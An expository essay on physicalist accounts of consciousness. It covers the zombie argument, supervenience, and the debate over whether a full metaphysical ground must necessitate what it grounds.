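# Weak and strong grounding in physicalist accounts of consciousness

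## The zombie argument and what physicalism seems to require

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical or is nothing over and above the physical. Physicalists hold that a person's thoughts and feelings ultimately depend on the makeup of their brain, body and surroundings, with no immaterial mind involved. Dualists hold that experience is something in addition to the physical world, however closely the two go together. Many physicalists now describe the dependence of mind on matter as grounding, a noncausal relation in which some facts hold in virtue of others. They disagree about whether the facts that fully account for an experience must also guarantee it in every possible world, that is, in every complete way things could have been.

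Much of that dispute centers on a thought experiment. A zombie, in the philosophers' sense, is a being physically identical to a conscious person that has no experience. Its neurons fire in the same order and it cries out when it stubs its toe, but it feels nothing. Almost nobody thinks that zombies exist, but the claim that they *could* have existed is a problem for physicalism. If all the physical facts could have been in place without anyone feeling anything, experience looks like an extra ingredient in our world.

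### Identity and multiple realizability

A physical fact is the kind of fact that physics describes, or one that consists entirely of such facts. A phenomenal fact is a fact about what it is like to have an experience, such as the fact that someone feels pain. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, explains why phenomenal facts are harder to place in a physical world than other facts about the mind. A scientist can explain how a creature tells stimuli apart, or reports on its own states, just by finding a mechanism that does so. But even after finding every such mechanism, the scientist can still ask why its operation comes with any experience at all. Chalmers calls this the hard problem.

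The main reason for thinking that experience must nonetheless be physical is causal. Daniel Stoljar summarises the argument in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Whatever has a cause has a physical cause, so human actions have physical causes. But beliefs, desires and perceptions cause human actions too, and so these states must themselves be physical. (The argument also needs the assumption that an action does not have two independent sets of causes, one physical and one mental.)

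The simplest way to make mental states physical is to hold, as identity theorists do, that each type of mental state is a type of physical state, as water is H2O. Their stock example is that pain is the stimulation of C-fibres, a class of nerve fibre. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor pressed the best-known objection, multiple realizability, which says that creatures with very different biology can share a psychological state. If pain were the same property as C-fibre stimulation, nothing without C-fibres could be in pain, which seems implausible. Stoljar makes a similar point about law in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001). The United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit has legal power over lower courts. It is hard to believe that this power is identical with any physical property, yet its existence does not threaten physicalism.

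Considerations like these lead many to nonreductive physicalism, the form of physicalism that denies that mental properties are identical with physical properties. A nonreductive physicalist can still say that each particular pain is a particular brain event. This is not enough for physicalism, because property dualists say it too, and add that the brain event has a further, nonphysical property of hurting. So the nonreductive physicalist needs to explain how mental properties relate to physical ones, if not by identity.

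### Supervenience

For some decades, the standard account of physicalism was supervenience. The mental supervenes on the physical when there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. David Lewis illustrates the idea with a dot-matrix picture, which may be symmetrical or cluttered but consists only of a dot or no dot at each point. Two pictures could not differ in their symmetry without differing in a dot somewhere. Likewise, if physicalism is true, a world that matches ours physically ought to match it in every other way.

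The requirement that every physical duplicate of our world be exactly like it is too strong. A physicalist has no reason to deny that a world could match ours particle for particle but also contain ghostly ectoplasm that affects nothing, since physicalism is a claim about what our world contains. Such a world would not be exactly like ours. Frank Jackson's solution, which Stoljar discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Physicalism*, was to restrict the requirement to minimal physical duplicates, which are worlds with all the physical facts of ours and nothing added. The ectoplasm world has something added, so it no longer counts against physicalism.

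Even after the repair, few philosophers now think that supervenience is all there is to physicalism. Kit Fine's example of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates illustrates why. The set exists in every possible world where Socrates does, so the facts about the set supervene on the facts about Socrates, yet a set is a very different sort of thing from a man. A dualist could similarly say that pain is distinct from anything in the brain even though the brain necessitates it. Some reply that this sort of dualism is incoherent because there are no necessary connections between distinct things, but that principle, known as Hume's dictum, is disputed. The more common response has been to look for a closer relation than supervenience, and grounding is one candidate.

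The zombie argument depends on the converse point. Supervenience may be too little for physicalism, but is it at least required?

### What God would have to do

Most philosophers who answer yes have in mind something like the picture in Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Kripke imagines God creating the world and asks what He must do to make heat. He need only create molecular motion. If the molecules are agitated enough, there is heat, even if nobody feels it, and making creatures who feel the motion as heat is a further task. Pain seems different. After God makes creatures with C-fibres and ensures that the fibres are stimulated, He still seems to have work to do, because He could apparently have let the creatures feel the stimulation as a tickle, as warmth, or not at all. This appearance can't be explained away as it can with heat, because heat can exist without being felt and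 pain cannot.

Kripke aims this argument mainly at identity theorists. Identical things could not have been distinct, so if pain is C-fibre stimulation, no possible world contains one without the other. But he also thinks, as he says in his closing remarks, that materialism must hold that mental facts depend on physical facts "in the straightforward sense of following from them by necessity." This condition applies to nonreductive physicalists too.

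Robert Kirk had argued for much the same condition in two 1974 papers that put zombies forward as a counterexample to physicalism. Kirk said that physicalists must accept an Entailment Thesis, which holds that the purely physical truths in some sense entail the mental truths. He explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* that a physicalist has to say that God, by fixing the physical facts, did everything necessary to fix the facts about thoughts and feelings, in which case a zombie world is impossible.

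Physicalists need zombies to be ruled out by more than the laws of nature, because a dualist can agree that brains like ours always come with experience, given the laws that happen to link them. The physical facts have to metaphysically necessitate experience, where A necessitates B when B holds in every possible world where A holds, whatever the laws of nature there. Kirk (2013) came to ask for more than this in *The connection from physical to mental*, because some dualists accept even the necessity. He concludes that physicalists should treat mental truths as redescriptions of a reality that physics could in principle specify. If you have the right aggregate of particles, for example, you have a pebble, and it is incoherent to assert the first and deny the second. He thinks the same is true of experience, except that nobody need be able to work out the connection by reasoning alone, since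 we learn what experiences are like only by having them.

Some notation makes the shared commitment exact. Let P state all the physical truths about our world and then add "and that is all", so that P is true only in minimal physical duplicates of our world. Let Q be a phenomenal truth, for instance that someone feels pain. Write □ for "in every possible world" and ◇ for "in some possible world". The physicalist then seems to need

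□(P → Q)

while the possibility of a world physically like ours, and without pain, amounts to

◇(P and not-Q).

The conditional P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false. So the first formula means that no possible world has P true and Q false, and the second means that some possible world does. Each is the negation of the other, so nobody can consistently accept both.

The words "and that is all" matter most when Q is a negative truth, such as that nobody in a certain empty room is in pain. A physicalist can allow that there might have been a world with our physics and also a suffering ghost in that room. Without the rider, P would be true and Q false in such a world, so physicalism would fail because of a possibility it can allow. If Q concerns one person, P and not-Q requires only that she alone is a zombie, not everyone, or even just that she sees a slightly different shade at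 the edge of her visual field.

### Chalmers's argument

With this in place, the argument that Chalmers made famous is short:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.

It follows that physicalism is false. The logic is beyond dispute, so a physicalist has to reject a premise.

"Conceivable" has a stricter sense here than in ordinary talk. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers counts a claim as conceivable when one cannot rule it out a priori, that is, by reasoning without observation. He distinguishes claims that a given person fails to rule out on first consideration from claims that nobody could rule out even on ideal reflection. The negation of a difficult theorem may be conceivable in the first sense, since most people will not spot the contradiction,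 but not in the second, ideal sense. A flying pig is conceivable in both senses. Only ideal conceivability is a guide to possibility, so the first premise claims that no amount of reasoning from P would expose a contradiction in the idea of a zombie.

Chalmers supports the conceivability of zombies partly by imagining that a population of tiny people takes over the work of your neurons, passing signals to one another by phone. Whether the whole system would be conscious seems to be an open question, so we can conceive of the system not being conscious. It is then hard to see why putting neurons back in place of the people should settle the question.

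Kripke's work raises an objection to the second premise. Water is H2O, and so it is H2O in every possible world. But nobody could have found this out by reasoning alone, so "water is not H2O" is conceivable but impossible. Chalmers replies that someone who conceives of this is still conceiving of a genuine possibility, a world whose lakes and rivers hold some other watery liquid, XYZ. The sentence can be evaluated at that world in two ways. If we suppose that our own world turns out to be like that, then water is not H2O and the sentence is true. If we hold fixed that our water is H2O and ask how things might have gone, then XYZ would not have been water and the sentence is false. Two-dimensional semantics keeps track of both evaluations. Chalmers calls a sentence primarily possible if it is true at some world when evaluated in the first way, and secondarily possible if it is true at some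 world when evaluated in the second. He claims that ideal conceivability entails primary possibility. The water case is consistent with this, because "water is not H2O" is primarily possible.

Physicalism, though, requires only that zombies be *secondarily* impossible, so the argument needs one more step. For Q the two evaluations plausibly agree, because anything that feels like pain is pain. For P they may differ. Perhaps "mass" picks out whatever property plays a certain role, such as resisting acceleration, and a different property plays that role in other worlds. A world could then share the structure of our physics but have different intrinsic properties filling that structure. If its inhabitants are zombies because it lacks our world's intrinsic properties, then consciousness in our world depends on those properties, which physics does not describe. This view is Russellian monism,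 named after Bertrand Russell, and Chalmers concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true. He allows that Russellian monism may count as a kind of physicalism, but one that many physicalists will not want.

### Which premise to reject

Chalmers sorts physicalist replies into three types (he uses "materialism" for physicalism). Type-A materialists, including Gilbert Ryle and Daniel Dennett, reject the first premise. They hold that once we have explained everything the brain does, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Dennett says that people who think they have imagined a zombie have not imagined it thoroughly enough. Type-A materialists often compare consciousness with life, which once seemed to need something beyond mechanism. Chalmers answers that the vitalists doubted whether physical processes could explain functions such as growth and reproduction,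 whereas the doubt about consciousness remains after we have explained all the functions. He admits that the dispute tends to come down to intuition at this point, and he considers type-A materialists a distinct minority even among materialists.

Type-C materialists also reject the first premise, read as a claim about ideal conceivability. They grant that we can conceive of zombies now, but expect that we won't be able to once we have better concepts or better science. Thomas Nagel compares our position to that of the pre-Socratic philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. It is hard to see what sort of discovery would make the difference. Chalmers argues that physics describes structure and dynamics, that only further truths about structure and dynamics can be derived from these, and that truths about experience are not of this kind. He therefore expects the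 type-C view to collapse into one of the others.

Type-B materialists, such as Brian Loar and David Papineau, accept the first premise and reject the second. They hold that zombies are conceivable but impossible, much as it is impossible for water not to be H2O. Many of them identify experience with a physical state, but Chalmers notes that they need only claim that physical states necessitate phenomenal states. Type-B materialism is therefore a natural position for nonreductive physicalists, who want □(P → Q) without the identity.

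The type-B materialist has to accept a kind of necessity that Chalmers thinks occurs nowhere else. Given the whole physical truth, one could deduce that water is H2O but not that a brain state brings pain with it, so the type-B materialist has to take the connection between brain state and pain as basic. Elsewhere in science, a basic connection like this would be a fundamental law linking two distinct things, which is what a dualist believes in. Goff and Papineau reply in *What's Wrong with Strong Necessities?* that such necessities may be quite ordinary. "Cicero is not Tully" is conceivable, since the two names carry little information about who bears them, but it is far from obvious that any real possibility corresponds to it. Chalmers can always find some extra content in the names (being the person at the other end of the chain of uses of "Cicero", for example), and Goff and Papineau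 regard the exchange of cases as inconclusive. They add that even if there were no other examples, a physicalist could hold that our concepts of experience are special. This seems right, but it shows only that the type-B view is coherent, not whether anyone should believe it.

Other objections target the second premise. Keith Frankish asks us to conceive of anti-zombies, duplicates of ourselves who are conscious purely because of the physical facts. If anti-zombies are conceivable too, the same inference makes them possible, but zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. Chalmers's best reply seems to be to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable. In *The Necessity of Conceivability*, Allen and Cumpa object that the argument requires zombies to be conceivable in every possible world. This is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's view that causal powers, presumably including those that let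 us conceive of things, could have been different.

The third premise has drawn far less discussion than the other two. Chalmers describes it as "relatively uncontroversial", and for anyone who accepts □(P → Q) as a condition on physicalism, it follows directly from the contradiction between the two formulas. Kirk's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only two dissenters. Stephan Leuenberger (2008) suggests that a physicalist can allow worlds physically like ours in which something nonphysical blocks consciousness. This is compatible with □(P → Q), since such a world has something added to the physical facts. Lei Zhong (2021) goes further and challenges the assumption that physicalism requires supervenience.

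Against blockers, Kirk objects that if a conscious state is identical with a physical state, or constituted by one, then no possible world has the physical state without the conscious one. The claim about identity is Kripke's and looks decisive, but the claim about constitution is less obvious. A nonreductive physicalist denies that mental and physical properties are identical, so she needs some other reason to think that the physical facts that account for a pain could not have held without the pain.

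## What weak grounding and strong grounding are

Nonreductive physicalists want a relation looser than identity and tighter than supervenience, and many have settled on grounding. It is easiest to understand through cases where it is clear which fact depends on which. A scarlet ball is red because it is scarlet, but it is not scarlet because it is red, since a red ball could be crimson instead. If it is raining and it is Monday, the fact that it is raining and Monday holds because it is raining and because it is Monday. The set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does, not the other way around.

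None of these is a case of causation. The ball's being scarlet does not make it turn red a moment later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) gives the more everyday example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. Picketing is not the same as striking, because drivers can also strike by following every safety rule so carefully that work slows down. Picketing also doesn't cause the strike, whose cause would be something like an earlier dispute over benefits.

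Rosen (2010), in *Metaphysical Dependence*, concedes that nobody knows how to define this relation in more basic terms. He doesn't think this disqualifies it, since philosophers constantly use metaphysical necessity, which has no such definition either. Instead, he offers principles about how the relation behaves. No fact grounds itself, even partly. If one fact helps to ground another, the second does not help to ground the first. Every fact in a ground must also contribute something, so a ground combined with an irrelevant fact is usually no longer a ground. For example, the fact that a ball is scarlet grounds the fact that it is red, but the facts that it is scarlet and that today is Monday do not together ground the fact that it is red.

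### Full and partial ground

The fact that it is raining is a partial ground of the fact that it is raining and Monday, because it contributes to that fact but is not enough on its own. The fact that it is raining and the fact that it is Monday together are a full ground, which needs nothing added to account for what it grounds. Rosen defines a partial ground as any fact that belongs to some full ground. Picketing is also only a partial ground of the strike, since people who have never worked for the company could stand outside it with the same placards.

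A fact can have more than one full ground. In Rosen's example, Feldman is both a doctor and a lawyer, so the fact that he is a doctor or a lawyer has two full grounds, each sufficient on its own. Kit Fine uses cases like this to argue that full ground can't be defined in terms of partial ground, as a Harvard University handout, *Fine on Grounding (Pt. 2)* (2013), explains. When p and q are both true, "p or q" and "p and q" have the same partial grounds, p and q. But p alone fully grounds "p or q" and not "p and q", so a fact's partial grounds don't determine its full grounds.

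Physicalists need full grounds, because a dualist can accept partial ones. A dualist might say that Ann is in pain partly because of her brain state and partly because of either her soul or a fundamental law that links brain states to experiences. Grounding physicalism rules out both explanations. *Type-R physicalism* (Moorfoot 2024) defines it as the view that every fact either is a basic physical fact or is fully grounded in basic physical facts.

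*Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, allows physical facts to ground facts about consciousness by way of chemical, biological or neurological facts. This relies on grounding being transitive, meaning that if A grounds B and B grounds C, then A grounds C. Most theorists accept transitivity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a counterexample from Jonathan Schaffer. A metal globe has its exact shape partly because of a small dent, and it is roughly spherical because of its exact shape. Yet it seems to be roughly spherical despite the dent, not because of it. Jon Litland replies that the dent does contribute, since the dent and the shape of the rest of the globe together account for its being roughly spherical. Even if Schaffer is right, the dent only partially grounds the exact shape, so the example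 may not undermine transitivity in cases where each fact fully grounds the next.

### Why necessitation is not enough

In every case of full grounding so far, the ground also metaphysically necessitates what it grounds. But necessitation is not sufficient for grounding. Since 2 + 3 = 5 in every possible world, every fact necessitates that 2 + 3 = 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this includes facts about German Expressionist art, which have nothing to do with why 2 + 3 = 5.

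Necessitation can also run in the opposite direction from grounding. The set whose only member is Socrates could not exist without him, so its existence necessitates his but does not ground it.

Rosen finds the same gap in a real dispute over the nature of law. Legal positivists hold that social facts, such as the acts of officials, fully ground the law. Their opponents hold that moral facts contribute too. Both sides can agree that two worlds could not differ in their laws without differing socially, because an opponent of positivism may think that the social facts necessitate the moral facts. The two sides then accept the same supervenience claims but still disagree about why it is illegal to keep a tiger in Princeton. The same is true of physicalists and those dualists who accept that brain states necessitate pains.

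So a fact can necessitate another without grounding it. It is much more controversial whether a fact can fully ground another without necessitating it.

### Factivity, Entailment and Internality

Jessica Wilson has complained that "the physical grounds the mental" is largely uninformative, partly because theorists disagree about how grounding relates to necessity. One remedy is to specify which principles the grounding obeys. Leuenberger (2013) states three candidates in *Grounding and Necessity*. Let Γ stand for one or more facts and A for a single fact. Γ < A means "the facts in Γ fully ground A", O(Γ) means "all the facts in Γ obtain", and O(A) means "A obtains". The symbol ∧ means "and", and □ means, as before, "in every possible world". Each principle is meant to hold necessarily, for any Γ and A.

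**Factivity:** if Γ < A, then O(Γ) ∧ O(A).

**Entailment:** if Γ < A, then □(O(Γ) → O(A)).

**Internality:** if Γ < A, then □((O(Γ) ∧ O(A)) → Γ < A).

Factivity requires that a ground and what it grounds both obtain. If the ball is green, its being scarlet doesn't ground anything. Entailment requires that a ground necessitate what it grounds. If the ball's being scarlet grounds its being red, then the ball is red in every possible world where it is scarlet. Internality requires that if one fact grounds another, it does so in every world where both obtain.

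Grounding claims can be true without being necessarily true. If every true grounding claim were necessary, then by Factivity every ground would obtain in every possible world, and the ball's being scarlet could not ground anything, because the ball might not have been scarlet.

Leuenberger observes that Entailment and Internality are logically independent. A world where the ball is scarlet but not red would refute Entailment but not Internality, which concerns only worlds where the ball is both. If instead the ball were red in every world where it is scarlet, but in some of those worlds for an entirely different reason, Entailment would hold and Internality would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that a principle worded like Internality entails necessitation, but this seems to be a slip. Necessitation does follow from Fabrice Correia's stronger principle that a ground cannot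 obtain without grounding what it actually grounds. Given Factivity, Correia's principle yields both Entailment and Internality.

### The two kinds of grounding

A full ground accounts for a fact completely. Strong grounding is full grounding that satisfies Entailment, meaning that the grounded fact holds in every possible world where the ground does. Weak grounding is full grounding that does not satisfy Entailment, so in some possible world the ground holds and the fact does not. A weak ground is still a full ground, which distinguishes it from a partial ground. For example, the fact that it is raining does not guarantee that it is raining and Monday, because it is only part of the ground, which also includes the fact that it is Monday.

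For Rosen, all grounding is strong. He treats Entailment as one of the principles that govern the relation, and he illustrates it with consciousness. A materialist holds that neural facts ground the facts about experience and hence necessitate them, whereas a dualist may hold that neural facts merely cause experiences according to contingent laws, that is, laws that could have been different. The post on the Blog of the APA also takes grounding physicalism to have consequences for what is possible. For any fact p about consciousness, there must be some collection Δ of physical facts such that

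□(∧Δ ⊃ p)

where ∧Δ is the conjunction of everything in Δ, and ⊃ means the same as →. This is close to the physicalist's formula □(P → Q) from the zombie argument, applied to one fact about consciousness at a time. Getting there from the claim that physical facts fully ground p requires Entailment, and someone who believes in weak grounding will not grant it.

Most authors name the rival theories rather than the two kinds of grounding, and "strong" and "weak" are not the standard labels for the two kinds. Skiles (2014), in *Against Grounding Necessitarianism*, uses "grounding necessitarianism" for the thesis that full grounds always necessitate what they ground, and "grounding contingentism" for its denial. He counts Rosen, Paul Audi and Shamik Dasgupta among the necessitarians and Schaffer, Leuenberger and Jonathan Dancy among the contingentists, who are the minority. In the terms used above,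 necessitarians believe that all full grounding is strong, and contingentists believe that some of it is weak. Contingentists typically accept that conjuncts necessitate their conjunction. A contingentist could also consistently hold that brain states strongly ground pains and that weak grounding occurs only in other cases.

Moorfoot distinguishes deterministic from stochastic grounding, by analogy with causation. A deterministic ground settles whether the further fact holds, while a stochastic ground leaves this to chance. Deterministic grounding is strong and stochastic grounding is weak. But "weak" and "stochastic" are not interchangeable, because a ground might also fail to guarantee its result for reasons unrelated to chance.

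### Two of Fine's distinctions

Fine also uses the term "weak ground", but in a different sense. He contrasts it with strict ground, the ordinary kind, in which no fact grounds itself. Weak ground in his sense includes strict ground and also lets every fact ground itself. The Harvard University handout quotes Fine's image of an explanatory hierarchy in which strict ground takes us down and weak ground may also take us sideways. For example, for John to marry Mary is for Mary to marry John, so each fact weakly grounds the other. Lovett (2019), in *The logic of ground*, suggests that A weakly grounds B if A strictly grounds B, or if for A to be the case just is for B to be the case. deRosset (2014), in *On Weak Ground*, finds Fine's notion obscure and shows how to develop a logic of grounding that does not take it as basic.

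In Fine's sense, every fact is a weak ground of itself. Since every fact also necessitates itself, a weak ground can necessitate what it grounds. On Lovett's account of the term, an identity theorist can say that C-fibre stimulation is a weak ground of pain, but she will also say that zombies are impossible. *Entailment* defines strong and weak grounding so that no fact can ground itself, which makes them both closer to what Fine calls strict ground.

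Fine also distinguishes varieties of grounding by the kind of necessity involved. According to Berker (2015), he recognises metaphysical, natural and normative varieties, though Berker himself argues that ethics and metaphysics employ the same notion. Something is naturally necessary if it holds in every possible world that shares our laws of nature, and metaphysically necessary if it holds in every possible world, including those with other laws. A net force on a particle makes it accelerate as a matter of natural necessity, but perhaps there could have been different laws of motion, under which it would not. Fine thinks that every variety of grounding involves some kind of necessity, as Skiles notes, but that the necessity need not be metaphysical.

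Leuenberger distinguishes weak grounding from natural grounding, which also does not satisfy Entailment. Suppose that experiences are fundamental features of the world and that fundamental laws tie them to brain states, which is roughly the kind of dualism that Chalmers finds attractive. Brain states would then naturally ground pains, but pain would still be something in addition to the physical world. A physicalist who believes in weak grounding has to make the stronger claim that the brain state accounts for the pain in the same sense in which being scarlet accounts for being red. She denies only that the brain state guarantees the pain.

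### One pain in many worlds

Suppose Ann has just hit her thumb with a hammer. Let B be the fact that her brain is in a certain physical state and Q the fact that she is in pain, and suppose that B fully grounds Q in our world. Possible worlds then fall into five kinds.

| Kind of world | If B strongly grounds Q | If B weakly grounds Q |
|---|---|---|
| B and Q hold, and B grounds Q (as in ours) | Possible | Possible |
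| B and Q hold, but B does not ground Q | Possible, unless Internality is true | Possible, unless Internality is true |
| B holds and Q does not | Impossible | Possible |
| Q holds and B does not | Possible | Possible |
| Neither holds | Possible | Possible |

The two columns differ only in the third row. A world of the second kind might be one in which Ann's pain belongs to an immaterial soul and her brain contributes nothing to it. The fourth row allows for multiple realizability. The ground entails what it grounds, but not the reverse, so even if the grounding is strong, Ann could have been in pain with a different brain state, or with no C-fibres at all.

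A world with B but without Q is not necessarily a zombie world. Perhaps Ann has taken a painkiller there, and B did not include the absence of painkillers, even though that absence made a difference. In that case B weakly grounds Q, but all the physical facts together might still guarantee that she is in pain. For zombies to be possible, B must fail to necessitate Q however many physical facts we add to it. Leuenberger makes this stronger claim about the experience of seeing red, which he thinks no collection of physical facts necessitates. If B strongly grounds Q, then B necessitates Q, and so does B together with any further facts, because adding facts never removes necessitation, though it often removes grounding.

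Suppose there is a world where Ann and her surroundings are physically just as they are here, but she feels nothing. Unless the difference is a matter of luck, something must explain why the physical facts give rise to pain here and not there. For Leuenberger, the other world contains an extra, nonphysical item that prevents the physical facts from giving rise to pain. Such an item is a blocker, and weak grounding of this sort can be called blocked.

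Another option is to say that the laws are different. An abstract from the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics of Consciousness Seminar* (2021) proposes that physical properties ground mental ones in accordance with contingent metaphysical laws, which are general principles about which kinds of fact ground which others. If these laws could have been different, Ann's brain state might have grounded no pain. This works only if the law is not itself one of the grounds. If Ann's brain state and the law together grounded her pain, her brain state would be only a partial ground, and combined with an exceptionless law it would guarantee the pain. Rosen considers a materialist view of this kind, on which neural facts and contingent psychophysical laws jointly ground the facts about experience.

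The remaining form of weak grounding, which Moorfoot defends, is chancy. The world where Ann feels nothing can have the same physical facts and laws as ours, and no blocker. Her brain state had some chance of grounding pain but was not certain to, and in that world it did not.

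## Whether a full ground must guarantee what it grounds

If Entailment is true, it rules out every kind of weak grounding, whether the grounding would depend on the absence of a blocker, on a contingent law or on chance. Most philosophers who write about grounding accept Entailment, but few have argued for it at length. Trogdon (2013), in *Grounding*, set out to supply an argument, and others have appealed to the demands of explanation or to laws of metaphysics. None of these arguments depends on anything special about consciousness, and neither does the most discussed kind of counterexample, which concerns ordinary generalizations.

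### Arguments from essence, explanation and law

Trogdon uses Kit Fine's notion of essence, on which a thing's essence, or nature, is what it is to be that thing. Being human is plausibly part of Socrates' nature, but belonging to the set whose only member is Socrates is not, even though he belongs to that set in every world where he exists.

Suppose Frank, who knows little chemistry, asks why the bonds between a Fabergé egg's molecules make it fragile. If he learned exactly what fragility is and what those bonds are, he would have nothing left to ask. Trogdon thinks every case of full grounding is like this, and argues as follows.

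1. If Γ fully grounds A, then for some possible rational person, knowing the natures of everything involved would be enough to close the question of why A should obtain given Γ.
2. Knowing those natures could close the question only if it is part of the nature of something involved that if Γ obtains, A obtains.
3. Whatever is part of a thing's nature is metaphysically necessary.

Γ therefore necessitates A. Paul Audi also ties grounding to natures. On his view, one fact can ground another only if the properties in the two facts are essentially connected, and an essential connection holds in every possible world.

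Skiles denies premise 2. Suppose Bob knows that a pocket contains only three coins and that each is copper. He can't sensibly wonder why all the coins in the pocket should be copper, given that these three are. But the natures of coins and copper don't determine how many coins the pocket contains. This reply seems to fail, because Trogdon requires that knowledge of the natures be enough by itself, and Bob also relies on knowing what is in the pocket. A contingentist does better to deny premise 1. Trogdon supports it largely by generalizing from clear cases, such as the grounding of "p or q" in p, and a contingentist can say that these cases are unrepresentative.

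The argument from explanation has a precursor in David Armstrong's work on truthmakers, the things in the world that make truths true. Armstrong says that if a truthmaker could have existed without making the truth true, it was insufficient and something must be added to it. Skiles replies that "insufficient" could mean either that the truthmaker does not necessitate the truth, which a contingentist admits, or that it does not fully explain the truth, which a contingentist denies. Armstrong gives no reason for inferring the second from the first.

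Louis deRosset argues that a full ground must guarantee what it grounds. "This atom is stable because it is oxygen" is a bad explanation, since some isotopes of oxygen decay quickly. He holds that a complete explanation rules out cases where the explaining facts hold but the explained fact does not. Skiles sets out the argument in three premises.

1. If Γ does not necessitate A, there is a possible case in which Γ obtains and A does not.
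2. If there is such a case, "A because Γ" is not a true and complete explanation.
3. If Γ fully grounds A, "A because Γ" is a true and complete explanation.

Skiles replies with an example from pool. A cue stroke sends the eight ball bouncing off the side of the table, but the same stroke would have had a different result under other laws or in other surroundings. If the stroke completely explains the bounce, then complete explanations can have exceptions and premise 2 is false. If a complete explanation must also include the laws and the surroundings, then a complete causal explanation includes more than causes. A complete metaphysical explanation might likewise include more than grounds, which puts premise 3 in doubt.

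How well this works depends on what grounding is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes unionists, who think grounding is itself a kind of explanation, from separatists, who think it is a kind of determination that backs explanations, as causation does. Separatists can easily say that a full explanation mentions more than the full ground, but unionists can't and have to deny premise 2 instead.

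In 2015 Tobias Wilsch proposed to explain grounding in terms of laws of metaphysics, which concern operations such as composition and set formation, by which some things give rise to others. On this account, Γ grounds A when the laws determine A on the basis of Γ. If the laws also hold in every possible world, A must obtain wherever Γ does. The most obvious reply for a contingentist is to deny that the laws hold in every world, since most philosophers think that the laws of nature do not. It is hard to imagine a world where Socrates exists and the set containing only him does not, but other grounding laws could be contingent even if the one for sets is necessary. A contingentist could also accept that the laws are necessary but deny that they are exceptionless, since a necessary law might give a ground only a certain chance of producing its result.

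### Three coins in a pocket

When a supposed full ground fails to necessitate the result, the usual response is to look for something missing. Socrates' death made Xanthippe a widow, but it would not have done so if the two had never married. Trogdon recommends looking for a further fact that is relevant to the explanation and that, added to the supposed ground, necessitates the result. If there is one, the supposed ground was only partial. Here the missing fact is that they were married.

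Skiles gives a counterexample that is harder to answer this way. It concerns accidental generalizations, which are true but could have been false under the same laws of nature. Let F be the property of being a coin in Ben's pocket and G the property of being copper.

1. The Fs are exactly a, b and c, and each of them is G. So all Fs are Gs.
2. The facts that a is G, that b is G and that c is G fully ground the fact that all Fs are Gs.
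3. In some possible world a, b and c are all copper, but Ben also has a steel coin, d, in his pocket. The three facts obtain there, and not all Fs are Gs.
4. So a full ground need not necessitate what it grounds.

Nobody disputes that Ben could have had a steel coin, so the argument depends on step 2. In its defense, Skiles argues that to make the generalization true, God would only have to put a, b and c in the pocket and make each of them copper. God would not also have to decree that the pocket contain no other coins.

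Skiles accepts that this works only because a, b and c are the only coins there, but he denies that this condition must therefore be part of the ground. He offers a parallel with the two lamps in his office. By switching on both, he makes it the case that every lamp in the office is on, but it was his officemate who made it the case that there are only two.

A necessitarian will still want to add a totality fact, the fact that certain things are all the things there are, or all the things of some kind. Rosen suggests that truths about absolutely everything have such facts among their grounds. A complete list of what exists is no help with the coins, however. Suppose that d is actually on Ben's desk. In a world where it is in his pocket instead, exactly the same things exist and a, b and c are still copper, but the generalization is false. The totality fact has to be about the pocket:

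**T:** a, b and c are the only coins in Ben's pocket.

With T added, the three facts do necessitate that all the coins are copper.

Skiles answers that T is itself an accidental generalization, so if full grounds necessitate, T needs a necessitating ground too. It would be very strange if T had no ground, because a fact about Ben's pocket would then be among the basic facts of the universe. Perhaps T is grounded in facts about whether each existing thing is a coin in Ben's pocket, plus the fact that nothing else exists. Those facts necessitate T, but then the fact that the Eiffel Tower is not a coin in Ben's pocket helps make it the case that all the coins in his pocket are copper, even though it seems irrelevant.

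The necessitarian might point out that "all the coins in Ben's pocket are copper" is logically equivalent to "everything is either copper or not a coin in Ben's pocket", and that the Eiffel Tower is relevant to the second claim. Skiles replies that equivalent facts can have different grounds. For example, the fact that p grounds the equivalent fact that not-not-p, but it does not ground itself.

Armstrong and Fine each posit a basic fact that certain things are everything there is. Skiles objects that the necessitarian would need another such fact for Ben's coins, another for the swans in Switzerland, and so on without end. He adds that Armstrong's and Fine's arguments for positing these facts assume that grounds necessitate what they ground.

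Trogdon and Witmer (2021), in *Full and Partial Grounding*, point out that T could have partial grounds but no full ground. Skiles assumes that T must have a full ground if it is not fundamental. The facts that a, b and c are each coins in Ben's pocket help to explain T, so T is not fundamental, but nothing completes the explanation. On this view, the facts that the coins are copper only partially ground the generalization. Its full ground also includes T, and together these facts necessitate it. Trogdon and Witmer think that this is the natural verdict in any case, because the three facts about copper do not explain the generalization in a fully satisfactory way.

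They have to give up Rosen's definition of a partial ground as a fact that belongs to some full ground. They argue that the definition was doubtful anyway, because it seems possible for physical facts to partly explain emergent mental facts that nothing fully explains. Their proposal also creates a problem for physicalists. If T has no full ground, then not every fact is either a basic physical fact or fully grounded in such facts. The formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this problem, since it concerns only mental facts and allows totality facts among their grounds.

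In *Grounding, Necessity, and Relevance*, Hirèche argues against the intuition behind step 2. If "All the coins in Ben's pocket are copper because a, b and c are" sounds complete, that is only because we take for granted that there are no other coins. The same thing happens in undisputed cases. Suppose a zoologist tells a friend that a fox they both see is a vixen because it is female. The friend is satisfied, since she already knows that it is a fox. But being female does not fully ground being a vixen, so what we leave unsaid can still be part of the ground. Likewise, God's decree about the copper is enough only given that there are no other coins in the pocket.

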